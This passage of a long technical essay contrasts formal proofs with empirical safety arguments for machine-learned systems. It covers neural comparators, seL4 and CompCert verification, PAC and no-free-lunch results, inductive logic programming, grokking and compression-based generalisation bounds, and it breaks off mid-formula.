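# Formal guarantees and empirical safety arguments for systems that learn from examples

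## Consistency by design and consistency from examples

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes mainly from training on examples or rewards, such as an image classifier, a speech recogniser or a large language model. Most learned systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the outputs match the examples well. In conventional software development, engineers first write down what the program must do, then write code to do it, and a reviewer can check the code against the written statement. If that statement is precise and covers every input in its scope, it is a specification.

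Conventional programs and trained networks can both behave consistently, meaning that they treat like cases alike. A conventional program has designed consistency when its specification and construction force its outputs to agree. A trained network's outputs agree, when they do, because the examples and the training procedure pushed them toward agreement. The distinction matters most for systems whose failures kill people, such as flight controls and reactor shutdown systems. Engineers in those fields have spent decades developing ways to show that software is safe, and their methods rely on the specification at nearly every step.

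### A comparator, written and trained

A component that receives two numbers and reports which is larger can be programmed in little more than a line: if *a* > *b*, return "first"; if *b* > *a*, return "second"; otherwise return "equal". Swapping the inputs flips the answer, a property called antisymmetry. The program is also transitive: if it ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, it ranks *a* above *c*. Both properties follow from the ordering of the numbers, so they hold for every input and don't need to be tested.

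A network can be trained to do the same job from hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, such as (3, 8) with the label "second" and (41, 7) with the label "first". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each pair. No term in that error links the answer on (3, 8) to the answer on (8, 3), or links three pairs into a chain. A well-trained network may satisfy both properties almost everywhere, but nothing in the training guarantees that it will.

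A designer can build a comparator so that swapping its two inputs always swaps its two outputs. Rigutini, Papini and colleagues (2023) did this in *SortNet*, a neural comparator for ranking documents. They paired each internal unit with another that has the same weights, but with the two input weights swapped and the two output weights swapped. The property then holds whatever values the weights take. They could not guarantee transitivity this way, so they looked for violations indirectly by sorting the same objects from different starting shuffles and with different algorithms. The resulting orders mostly matched, and the few that differed did so by one to five positions in a thousand. That is a good result for the objects they sorted, but another set could still contain a cycle.

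In *Neural Isomorphic Fields*, Sadeghi, Momtazi and Safabakhsh (2026) likewise build one property into a comparator and leave another to be learned, in this case for actual numbers. They run the network on both orders of a pair and average the two readings, which guarantees antisymmetry for any weights, but the network must learn transitivity. They also prove that at zero training loss the learned order would match the true one. Their trained network does not reach zero loss, and its measured accuracy on the order relation is 99.8 percent.

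One design guarantees both antisymmetry and transitivity. The network scores each number separately, and ordinary code compares the scores. Because the scores are themselves numbers, both properties hold whatever the network's weights are. But a design guarantees only the properties built into it, which need not include correctness. A network that scored 7 above 41 would rank 7 higher every time, whichever order the two numbers were presented in.

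People use large language models as comparators, although nobody built them for that purpose. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found in *LLMs Know More about Numbers than They Can Say* that models compared two numerals without error when both used the same notation. When one numeral was in scientific notation (5.7 × 10² against 580), seven small open models scored between 50 and 70 percent, where guessing would score 50. Two of the seven, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always picked whichever number came second, so they gave contradictory answers on nearly every pair when the numbers were swapped.

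Those two models are old, and GPT-4.1 already reached 94 percent on the same task, but newer models are still sensitive to order. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) reports that when the two items in a pair were swapped, GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answer on 12 to 19 percent of pairs, depending on the condition, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 28 to 45 percent. DeepSeek ran with a setting that removes deliberate randomness from the output, so chance is unlikely to explain its reversals. GPT-5.6 Terra ran with its default sampling, so some of its reversals may be noise.

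### From a hazard to a line of code

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that safety engineers begin with hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm, rather than with the component. Analysts look for hazards by asking, for instance, what would happen if a given output were late, wrong or missing. The team derives requirements from these hazards, describing what the system must bring about in the world. It then specifies how the system will behave to meet those requirements, and implements that behaviour. If the team discovers a hazard late, it returns to the start of the process.

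Suppose the comparator guards a pressure vessel. The hazard is that the vessel bursts, and the requirement is that the pump stops whenever the pressure exceeds a limit. Under the specification, the comparator takes the sensor reading and the limit and returns "first" exactly when the reading is larger. When it returns "first", a controller cuts the pump's power. The specification covers only these two numbers, so meeting it helps satisfy the requirement only if the reading tracks the pressure. If the sensor freezes, the vessel can burst even though the comparator meets its specification. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) gives the general form, which goes back to the requirements researchers Zave and Jackson, as *D, S ⊨ R*, meaning that the domain assumptions *D* and the specification *S* must together imply the requirements *R*.

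Whether the requirements would really keep the vessel safe is a matter of judgement, which engineers call validation. Three checks remain after it, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that in principle one can perform these with perfect accuracy:

- Intent: the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification.
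- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable effect. The usual culprit is a software library, where the team needs one function and installs a hundred.

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe states the standard mathematical form of the correctness check for NASA's purposes. A system is correct if, whenever it runs from a state where an initial condition ψ holds, it terminates in a state where a required condition φ holds. Writing φ down also defines what counts as a failure, which testers need to know as much as provers do.

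### What a full proof costs

The best-known program whose correctness has been checked by proof is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may access which memory and devices. It has 8,700 lines of C. According to Donaldson's (2026) memoir of his years in the field, the proofs that connect this code to its specification run to about 165,000 lines, or some nineteen for each line of code. The proofs use refinement. A top-level description states what each operation does but leaves some choices open. For example, it allows the scheduler to pick any program that is ready to run. A more detailed description settles those choices, and the C code implements it. The proof establishes that every step the code can take matches a step that the level above permits. The seL4 project summarizes the result as code that behaves as specified "and nothing more",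 which also covers much of innocuity.

Estimates of the labour vary with what one counts. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives about 12 person-years of engineering and $350 a line; Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives about 25 person-years for design, documentation, code and proof together, including new research and tools. Verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a specification twice as long means roughly four times the work. Changes are expensive as well. Donaldson recalls that one new feature, a way for programs to reply to one another's calls, took around a person-year to re-verify. (Language models can now write much of this kind of proof, which may alter the arithmetic.)

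Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification exposed 144 more. Since the proof was completed in 2009, the project reports no functional defects in the verified code, but small defects in every class of unverified code around it. Although the project is describing its own work, the contrast between the two kinds of code is hard to dismiss.

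CompCert, a verified compiler, has a similar history. A compiler translates the program that people write into the instructions a processor runs, and an error in that translation can invalidate any guarantee about the original. Leroy's theorem in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* states that if CompCert succeeds in translating a source program, and that program has some observable behaviour other than going wrong, then the compiled code has the same behaviour. Donaldson attributes about 6,000 of the development's 42,000 lines to the compiler and 32,000 to its correctness proof. Researchers later tested CompCert on random programs for about six processor-years. In its optimising core, they found none of the kind of errors they had found in every other compiler they tried. The faults they did find were in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the formal model of the processor,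 which omitted a limit on the size of a number.

### When examples take the place of the specification

For a learned system, the chain usually breaks at the specification. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes the consequences. A team that wants a camera to detect people can state that requirement, but nobody can write down, for every possible grid of pixels, whether it shows a person. So the team collects and labels images and trains a network to match the labels, which makes the labelled images the specification. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise describes training data as effectively encoding the requirements.

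A set of examples is a strange specification because it covers only the inputs it contains. In Goodloe's example of a classifier for bird pictures, developers may have many gigabytes of examples and still no statement of what makes something a hummingbird. This causes problems for all three checks. Checking intent means asking whether the examples represent the requirement, and Adelard expects mismatches between what the designers had in mind and what the data contains. Correctness is easy to check on the examples but undefined for any other input. To check innocuity, engineers must separate the parts of the implementation that serve a requirement from the parts that do not, and nobody knows how to do this for a large network's weights.

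Adelard identifies another break between design intent and behaviour. In conventional software, a wrong output can be traced to a fault, perhaps a misread sentence in the specification or a missing test in the code, and removing the fault removes the failure. A fixed network's errors are in principle just as systematic, but no one can characterise in advance the inputs that trigger them, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat them as if they were random. This has a large effect on method, because engineers who cannot analyse the causes of failures must count the failures instead.

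Learned systems are also harder to repair. A programmer who learns that the comparator mishandles negative numbers edits a line and can say which inputs the edit affects. Retraining a learned comparator on more negative pairs changes weights that also determine the answers for positive pairs. Adelard concludes that such changes affect behaviour across all inputs and are likely to introduce new errors, and that predicting their effect is infeasible for all but the simplest models. Any correction therefore means repeating all the tests. Repairing verified software can also be slow, as the seL4 team's person-year shows, but a proof that no longer goes through shows where the change did damage.

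Adelard argues that if someone could determine the expected output for every input, they could probably build the function without AI. But Goodloe's examples suggest that networks don't always lack a specification. Engineers know how to build collision-avoidance systems by conventional means, and they sometimes replace a conventional program with a network because the network needs less computing power, as it might in managing an aircraft's fuel. In such cases a specification exists, and engineers can judge the network against it. The trained comparator also has a complete specification, even though its weights are as hard to read as any other network's. A system can therefore lack traceability without lacking a specification. Even when no one can write a full specification, some requirements can be stated precisely. For example, no one can define which of two essays is better, but we can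 require that swapping the essays not change the winner.

### Two kinds of support for a safety claim

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for all inputs covered by stated assumptions. An empirical safety argument argues for safety from tests, measurements and operating experience. Both are conditional, since even a proof applies only where its assumptions hold.

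seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the kernel's theorems to apply to a real machine. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. Some 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must be right, and devices with direct access to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The specification must also be the one people wanted; as the seL4 project warns of formal proofs, "They prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

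An argument from testing also depends on assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby require that the tests follow the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the system receives in real use. The test oracle, which determines whether an output is right, must be correct, and the future must resemble the past. For example, a thousand correct shutdowns in summer are weak evidence that the system will shut down correctly in winter if the sensor drifts.

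A proof covers every input within its assumptions, whereas test evidence weakens as conditions differ more from those tested. Critical industries use both. They use analysis to gain confidence that faults are absent and testing to check that the assumptions hold, and they set out the combined reasoning in a document called a safety case.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

The word "consistency" causes confusion because three fields use it differently. In learning theory, a rule is consistent if it gives the right output on every training example; "fit to the examples" is a plainer name. People who use language models usually mean behavioural consistency, which is agreement among a system's own answers across repeated runs, rewordings and logically related questions. In statistics, an estimation method is consistent if its estimates converge on the true value as the data grows. This means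 that for any margin ε > 0, the probability of missing the true value by more than ε goes to zero.

A learner can be consistent in one sense but not in another, as a crude comparator for the whole numbers from 1 to 100 shows. The learner memorises every labelled pair it receives and answers "first" for all others, so it always fits its examples perfectly. There are 9,900 ordered pairs of different numbers. If the training pairs arrive at random with correct labels, about 37 percent of the possible pairs have still not appeared after 9,900 draws. "First" is wrong for roughly half of those, so the error rate is near 18 percent. The learner's behaviour is also inconsistent, because it picks 20 from (20, 60) and 60 from (60, 20) if neither pair has appeared. After 50,000 draws the error rate is about 0.3 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero with more draws, so the method is consistent in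 the statistician's sense.

A program can score each number by its negative and pick the number with the higher score. Its answers are consistent across every pair and chain, but they are wrong for every pair of different numbers.

Convergence is also a property of the learning method as the training set grows without limit. A deployed network has been trained on one finite set, and convergence alone does not establish how far that network is from the truth.

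## What agreement with the examples guarantees: inductive learning

A learner can fit every example it has received and still be wrong about every other input. How much a good fit means depends on which rules the learner could have chosen, so theorists describe learning as choosing from a set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class and written *H*. The learner receives a list of examples, each pairing an input from the set of possible inputs with its correct output, and returns one rule from *H*. For a neural network, every setting of the weights is a candidate, and training picks one.

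### Ruling out candidates

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the term "version space" around 1980. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) defines it as the set of candidates in *H* that give the right output on every example.

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, gives an example in which a program uses four yes-or-no features to predict which articles a person will read: whether the article is about crime, is academic, is local, and is about music. The candidate rules are conjunctions, such as "about crime and not local". Each conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each feature, which gives 3⁴ = 81 rules, and the rule that the person reads nothing brings the total to 82. Four of the book's five example articles eliminate all but two of the 82 rules.

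| Features the article has | Did the person read it? | Rules it eliminates | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| crime, music | yes | all that reject this article | 16 |
| crime | yes | all that require music | 8 |
| academic | no | "everything" and "anything not local" | 6 |
| crime, academic | yes | all that forbid academic articles | 2 |

The survivors are "anything about crime" and "anything about crime that is not local". They give different answers only for local crime articles, so the learner has a single answer for 12 of the 16 possible combinations of features after seeing four. A program can do this without listing all the candidates by storing only the most general and the most specific survivors, because every candidate between them also fits the examples.

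The predictions are right only if the person's taste is a conjunction. If the person also reads an article about music that has nothing to do with crime, no candidate fits, so the version space is empty. One mislabelled article can have the same effect.

If we allow every possible rule instead of only conjunctions, the 16 combinations of features give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules, and 4,096 of them agree with the same four articles. For any article the learner has not seen, exactly half of those 4,096 rules (2,048) predict that the person will read it, and the other half predict that they won't. More examples reduce the number of remaining rules, but those rules still split evenly on every unseen article.

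A learner therefore needs a basis other than fit for preferring one rule over another. This is called its inductive bias, and "bias" here does not imply unfairness. Allowing only conjunctions is a restriction bias. A learner can also keep all the rules and rank them, as decision-tree programs do when they favour small trees. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes Mitchell on other sources of bias he considered useful, including knowledge of the subject and analogy with rules learned earlier.

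### No free lunch

The tied vote is the core of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an example in which someone predicts each morning for three days, based on the previous days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method makes no mistakes in exactly one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. If all eight histories are equally likely, no method is more accurate on average than flipping a coin.

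Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a version without assuming that the histories are equally likely. If any learning algorithm for yes-or-no questions sees fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task on which some rule makes no errors but the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of returning a rule with an error of 1/8 or more.

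The proof uses 2*m* equally likely inputs, *m* training examples and every possible labelling of the inputs. For any input missing from the examples, the labellings fall into pairs that differ only on that input. The algorithm receives identical examples under both labellings in a pair and returns the same rule, so it is wrong about the missing input under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, it is therefore wrong on half of the inputs it has not seen. These make up at least half of all inputs, so its average error is at least a quarter. Some labelling must therefore give an error of at least a quarter.

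These results imply that all learning algorithms are equally good if every labelling of the world is equally likely, though people often overlook that condition. Under it, past examples carry no information about new ones, so nobody could learn anything. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that the theorems are a reason to assume this, but maintains that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another is relying on some assumption about which problems occur. For example, cross-validation chooses whichever method does best on examples held back from training. Wolpert argues that, without an assumption, there is no formal ground for preferring this to choosing whichever method does worst.

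Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has no better justification for weighing all problems equally. They also point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules, and provably do well relative to those candidates. This framing seems more useful for engineering because the assumption is written down where a reviewer can question it. Neither side thinks data alone can justify a prediction.

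### How many examples are enough

For a fixed, finite set of candidate rules, a short calculation shows what a perfect fit to the examples guarantees about a rule's accuracy on new inputs. It assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new inputs and that their labels are correct.

Define a rule's error as the probability that it is wrong on a fresh input, and call the rule bad if its error exceeds some tolerance ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets *m* independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, and the chance that at least one of them fits everything is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. So the probability that any bad rule survives is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving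 for *m* gives

*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, any candidate that fits them all has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a candidate is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded the theory of PAC learning on this idea in 1984.

Suppose a rule consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, so that there are 2²⁰ candidates, about a million. For ε = δ = 1 percent, the formula gives (13.86 + 4.61)/0.01, or 1,847 examples. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 70. Cutting the risk of a misleading sample from 1 percent to one in a million adds about 920. Accuracy is far more expensive, because *m* grows in proportion to 1/ε. An error of at most one in a million, still with 99 percent confidence, takes about 18.5 million examples. (The same arithmetic limits what failure-free testing can show.)

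When nothing restricts the set of candidate rules, its size becomes a problem. For 30 yes-or-no features, an error of 5 percent and 99 percent confidence, the textbook with the article example calculates that 752 examples are enough if the rule is a conjunction. If it could be any rule, the formula requires 14.9 billion examples, nearly fourteen times the number of possible inputs. For a neural network with a million weights, each stored in 64 bits, the formula would require about 4.4 billion examples for a 1 percent error. Large networks do well with fewer, and explaining why has required other bounds.

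The derivation also assumes that some candidate fits every example. When none does, the learner can return the one with the fewest mistakes, but the guarantee is weaker and requires more examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that 2 ln(2|*H*|/δ)/ε² examples are enough to bring the error within ε of the best candidate's error, which may itself be high. For the million candidates above, that is about 383,000 examples instead of 1,847.

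Sometimes no perfect rule exists. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input resolves, and proves that no model of any size can exceed it. The ceiling is 1 for comparing two numbers, but lower for choosing the better of two essays. More information can raise the ceiling if the missing facts exist, as when a medical diagnosis awaits a further test, but not if the right answer depends on taste.

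Another objection, from Wolpert, is that the 99 percent describes how often random training sets would lead to a good rule when the true rule is held fixed. An engineer has one training set and doesn't know the true rule, so concluding from the theorem that the learned rule is probably good requires an assumption about which true rules are likely. The theorem's error also counts inputs the learner has already seen, on which a rule that fits the examples makes no mistakes. This matters little when the examples are a tiny share of all inputs, but it can make a learner with no information about new pairs look better than it is, as the memorising comparator in the previous section showed.

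### What a small average error leaves open

The earlier comparator for whole numbers from 1 to 100 is trained on pairs drawn uniformly at random from the 9,900 ordered pairs of different numbers. One of its million candidate rules might be right on every pair except the ten where the first number is from 51 to 60 and the second is 50, for which it wrongly answers "second". Its error would be about 0.1 percent, well within the 1 percent tolerance. There is a 15 percent chance that none of those ten pairs appears among 1,847 random examples, in which case the rule would fit every example.

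Suppose an engineer installs this rule to guard the pressure vessel and sets the limit at 50. The comparator receives the reading first and the limit second. As the pressure climbs past 50, it reports at every reading from 51 to 60 that the limit is larger, so the pump keeps running. In training, the ten faulty pairs together made up one draw in a thousand, but on the vessel they are the readings the guard is meant to catch. The guarantee is still true, because it covers only the average error over the distribution that supplied the examples, regardless of which inputs the errors fall on.

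The rule also contradicts itself, picking 50 when given (55, 50) but 55 when given (50, 55). Its choices can form a cycle: it picks 55 over 52 given (55, 52), 52 over 50 given (50, 52), and 50 over 55 given (55, 50). The derivation allows this because no step compares a rule's answers on two inputs.

A stricter tolerance helps only up to a point. With 9,900 pairs, an error rate below one in a million means that no pair is wrong, although checking all 9,900 would be far easier than collecting 18.5 million examples. If the comparator accepts any two 32-bit numbers, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and an error rate of one in a million allows about 18 trillion wrong pairs.

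Restricting the candidates can prevent contradictions, as building antisymmetry into the comparators does, and it also reduces the number of examples the formula requires. For the numbers from 1 to 100 and ε = δ = 1 percent, the formula requires about 687,000 examples if *H* contains every possible comparator, 344,000 if it contains only the antisymmetric ones, and 37,000 if it contains only those that follow some fixed ranking of the hundred numbers. These figures are higher than necessary, since even the memorising learner gets its average error below 1 percent after about 39,000 draws, but restricting the candidates does reduce the number of examples needed.

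Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, makes this the main argument for simplicity in machine learning. A simpler set of candidate rules gives a better guarantee, but only relative to the best rule in the set, so we also need reasons to believe that the set contains a good rule. Those reasons are easy to give for the comparator because numbers have an order.

### Learned rules that people can read

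Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules, from examples. *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (2019) defines the task as finding a program *P* that, together with given background knowledge *B*, implies every positive example and none of the negative ones.

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, give the example of learning to return the last letter of a word. The examples are "machine" with *e*, "learning" with *g* and "algorithm" with *m*. The background knowledge defines the head of a list (its first element), its tail (everything after the head) and what it means for a list to be empty. An ILP system can then produce two rules:

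- *B* is the last element of *A* if *B* is the head of *A* and the tail of *A* is empty.
- *B* is the last element of *A* if *B* is the last element of the tail of *A*.

A reader can prove that this program is right for every word by showing that it is right for words of one letter, and that if it is right for words of some length, it is right for words one letter longer. The three examples alone could never justify that conclusion, since a table of the three words and their answers fits the examples equally well. The proof is possible because the reader can read the program and already knows what it should do.

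Cropper and Dumančić also describe a learned comparator. In 1992 Ross King and colleagues gave an ILP system pairs of drugs, labelled by which was more active, along with facts about their chemical structure. One of the rules it learned ranks drug *A* above drug *B* if *B* has no substitutions at positions 4 and 5, and the group at position 3 of each drug has certain properties, including that *A*'s is less flexible than *B*'s. Two groups can't each be less flexible than the other, so the rule never ranks two drugs above each other. Checking the remaining conditions shows that the rule is also transitive. Both proofs cover only this rule, and the system learned several, so two of them could still conflict. The proofs also don't show that the rule is true of drugs, but a chemist can read it and judge whether it makes sense.

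Readable rules are also easier to repair and reuse. Users can edit a rule by hand and extend the background knowledge without relearning the whole model. Learned rules are in the same language as the background knowledge, so a system can add them to it and build on them in later tasks. ILP often needs only a handful of examples. It is still used where people must be able to question a rule, as in *XAI-LAW* (2026), a tool for modelling and learning legal decisions.

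The person who sets up the problem has to do much of the work. Without restrictions there are infinitely many candidate programs, and *Set-like operations on propositional logic programs* (2026) describes the search space as typically large and poorly structured. They have to limit which relations a program may use and how many variables it may contain. Cropper and Dumančić call choosing these limits a major challenge, because limits that are too loose make the search infeasible and limits that are too tight can exclude the right program. They must also supply the relations, and although "head" and "tail" are easy to define for a word, it is harder to define relations that pick out a person in a camera image.

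## How neural networks come to follow rules, and where the rules stop

A neural network doesn't need anyone to define "head" and "tail". Its designers choose how many units it has and how they connect, and training sets the weights. This removes the main difficulty of inductive logic programming, but the candidate rules are again unrestricted. Many of them fit the training examples, and the network's behaviour on new inputs depends on which one training happens to reach.

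### How training picks one network

Training usually starts from small random weights. The procedure computes the network's outputs on some examples and measures their error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates the rate at which the loss would change as each weight increases. These rates make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the whole process thousands or millions of times.

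A model with two weights shows how gradient descent arrives at one rule when many fit the data. The model outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and correct output 5. Any weights with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error multiplied by the inputs, so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights go to (0.5, 1), where the output is 2.5, and then to (0.75, 1.5), where it is 3.75. Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (1, 2).

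Of all the weights that fit, (1, 2) is the closest to the starting point. A run that starts at (4, 0) ends at (4.2, 0.4), the closest fit to that starting point. Given the new input (1, 0), the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 4.2.

The preference for solutions close to the starting weights comes from the training procedure alone, not from a term in the loss, and researchers call it implicit bias. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for linear classifiers. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent approaches the one that leaves the widest gap on either side. The theorems for deep networks are weaker because the direction of each step depends on the current weights as well as the inputs.

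### Networks can memorise noise

Neural networks can generalise even when neither their size nor their training prevents them from memorising. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) showed that networks can memorise labels that follow no rule. The experiment used 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, with every label replaced by one drawn at random. A standard image network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set. On new images it scored about 10 percent, the same as guessing.

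With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 percent on the training set, and it scored about 86 percent on new images. Its capacity was the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference. The usual methods for discouraging memorisation can't explain much of it either, because they were off in both runs, and switching them on raised the score with true labels only to about 89 percent.

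### Why training tends to find rules that generalise

Some researchers credit the optimizer, as in the two-weight example. Chiang and colleagues (2023) challenged this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Instead of using gradient descent, they drew weights at random until they found a network that fit a small set of training images. They found that such networks did about as well on new images as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024) disputed part of this result in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture?*. In their experiments, wider networks generalised better when trained with gradient descent, but not when found by random draws. Both experiments had to use very few training images, because random guessing almost never fits many.

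Others think most of the preference comes from the architecture, which maps most weight settings to simple functions. Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, for which there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Random weights produced simple functions far more often than complicated ones. When the researchers changed the spread of the initial weights to weaken this preference, the networks could still fit their examples but generalised worse when the true function was simple. This is good evidence that simplicity bias matters, because the researchers changed the bias without changing the task. Simplicity is harder to measure for functions that take photographs or text as input.

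Compression offers a way to measure how much a large model has stored beyond the regularities in its data. If a short message is enough to reconstruct the model, it cannot have stored much else. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces much shorter messages than earlier methods did. At each training step, a "student" model generates many candidate batches of text, and a "teacher" model, trained on real data, selects one for the student to train on. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the seed of its random-number generator can regenerate all the candidates, so the message only has to record which ones the teacher selected. Each selection takes few bits to record when the student and teacher already agree.

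Larger language models are simpler by this measure, since they needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. Measured by code length, the models learned almost nothing from random strings, and more from text than from images. Qiu and colleagues point out that part of the large models' advantage comes from the extra computation their decoding uses. The message also reconstructs the student, which only approximates the teacher.

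These explanations overlap, since a simple function has a short description and an optimizer can favour simple functions. Compression is better seen as a measurement than as a cause, because it shows that training found a compressible network but not why. Researchers have watched the whole process in one small task.

### A rule emerges: modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 gives 37. Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Grokking* (2022) that small networks learning tasks like this one first memorised their examples and much later began to answer new questions correctly.

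Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network adds by rotation:

1. It converts each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It does this for five values of *k*.
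2. It combines the cosines and sines of the two numbers to get those of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Angles wrap around by themselves, so 150 and 37 come out the same.
3. It scores each possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), added up over the five values of *k*. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer.

Using five values of *k* widens the gap between the right answer's score and those of its neighbours. With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. With the network's own values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2. Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Accuracy collapsed when they removed these five frequencies, but removing everything else did not reduce it.

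The researchers could also follow the algorithm as it formed. By about step 1,400, the network had memorised its training pairs. Over the next 8,000 steps, the rotation algorithm grew steadily alongside the memorised answers, while accuracy on new pairs stayed poor. The memorised part then faded and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply, so what looked like a sudden leap was the end of a gradual change.

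The training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The rotation algorithm produces the right outputs with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Networks can also generalise without weight decay, although it looked necessary for a time. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) found that without it, rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic were stopping the learning early. Once the arithmetic was fixed, the networks generalised.

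Even here the task does not determine the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that modest changes to the architecture lead a network to add angles by a different method that gives the same answers.

The learned rule is correct for every pair, which anyone can confirm by running all 12,769. It covers only those pairs, because the network has no input for the number 113. To add on a clock with 114 hours, the network would have to train again, whereas a programmer would change one number in a line of code.

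### A bound that rewards short descriptions

The finite-class formula in the previous section divides the permitted risk of a misleading sample, δ, equally among all the candidates. A compression bound divides it unequally. Before seeing the data, someone fixes a code that assigns every candidate a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. A candidate whose string has *L* bits gets a share of δ equal to 2^(−*L*), and a property of such codes ensures that the shares add up to no more than δ. In its simplest form, as Qiu and colleagues give it, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ

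*R*(*h*) ≤ *R̂*(*h*) + Δ √((*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

Here *R̂*(*h*) is the average loss of network *h* on *n* independent training examples, *R*(*h*) is its expected loss on new examples from the same source, and Δ is the largest loss possible on one example. This is a special case of a PAC-Bayes bound, which uses a "prior" distribution over the candidates, chosen in advance, in place of the code. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that such a bound depends only on a network's prior probability and its performance on the data, so it holds for any training procedure.

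The network in the random-label experiment has 1.6 million weights, which take about 53 million bits to write out at 32 bits each. With 50,000 examples and δ = 1 percent, the bound on the error rate is 19 plus the training error. This bound is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. If someone could compress the network to 8,000 bits, the bound would be 0.24 plus the training error, which is informative.

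No one could give such a short description of the network that memorised random labels. It can reproduce 50,000 random choices among ten categories, so describing it must take about 166,000 bits or more, and at that length the bound again exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Description length can therefore distinguish a network that learned from one that learned nothing, which the number of weights alone could not do.

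Useful bounds on neural networks' error came slowly. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces them from Dziugaite and Roy's first success in 2017 to a 2022 guarantee of at most 40.9 percent error for the MobileViT network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Bounds for language models as large as LLaMA2 followed in 2024. Many of these guarantees cover a compressed or randomised version of the network instead of the one people use.

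For language models the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Qiu and colleagues use a version of the bound in which the gap between training loss and expected loss is at most

*C* ln *V* + (Σ + √2)√*C*,

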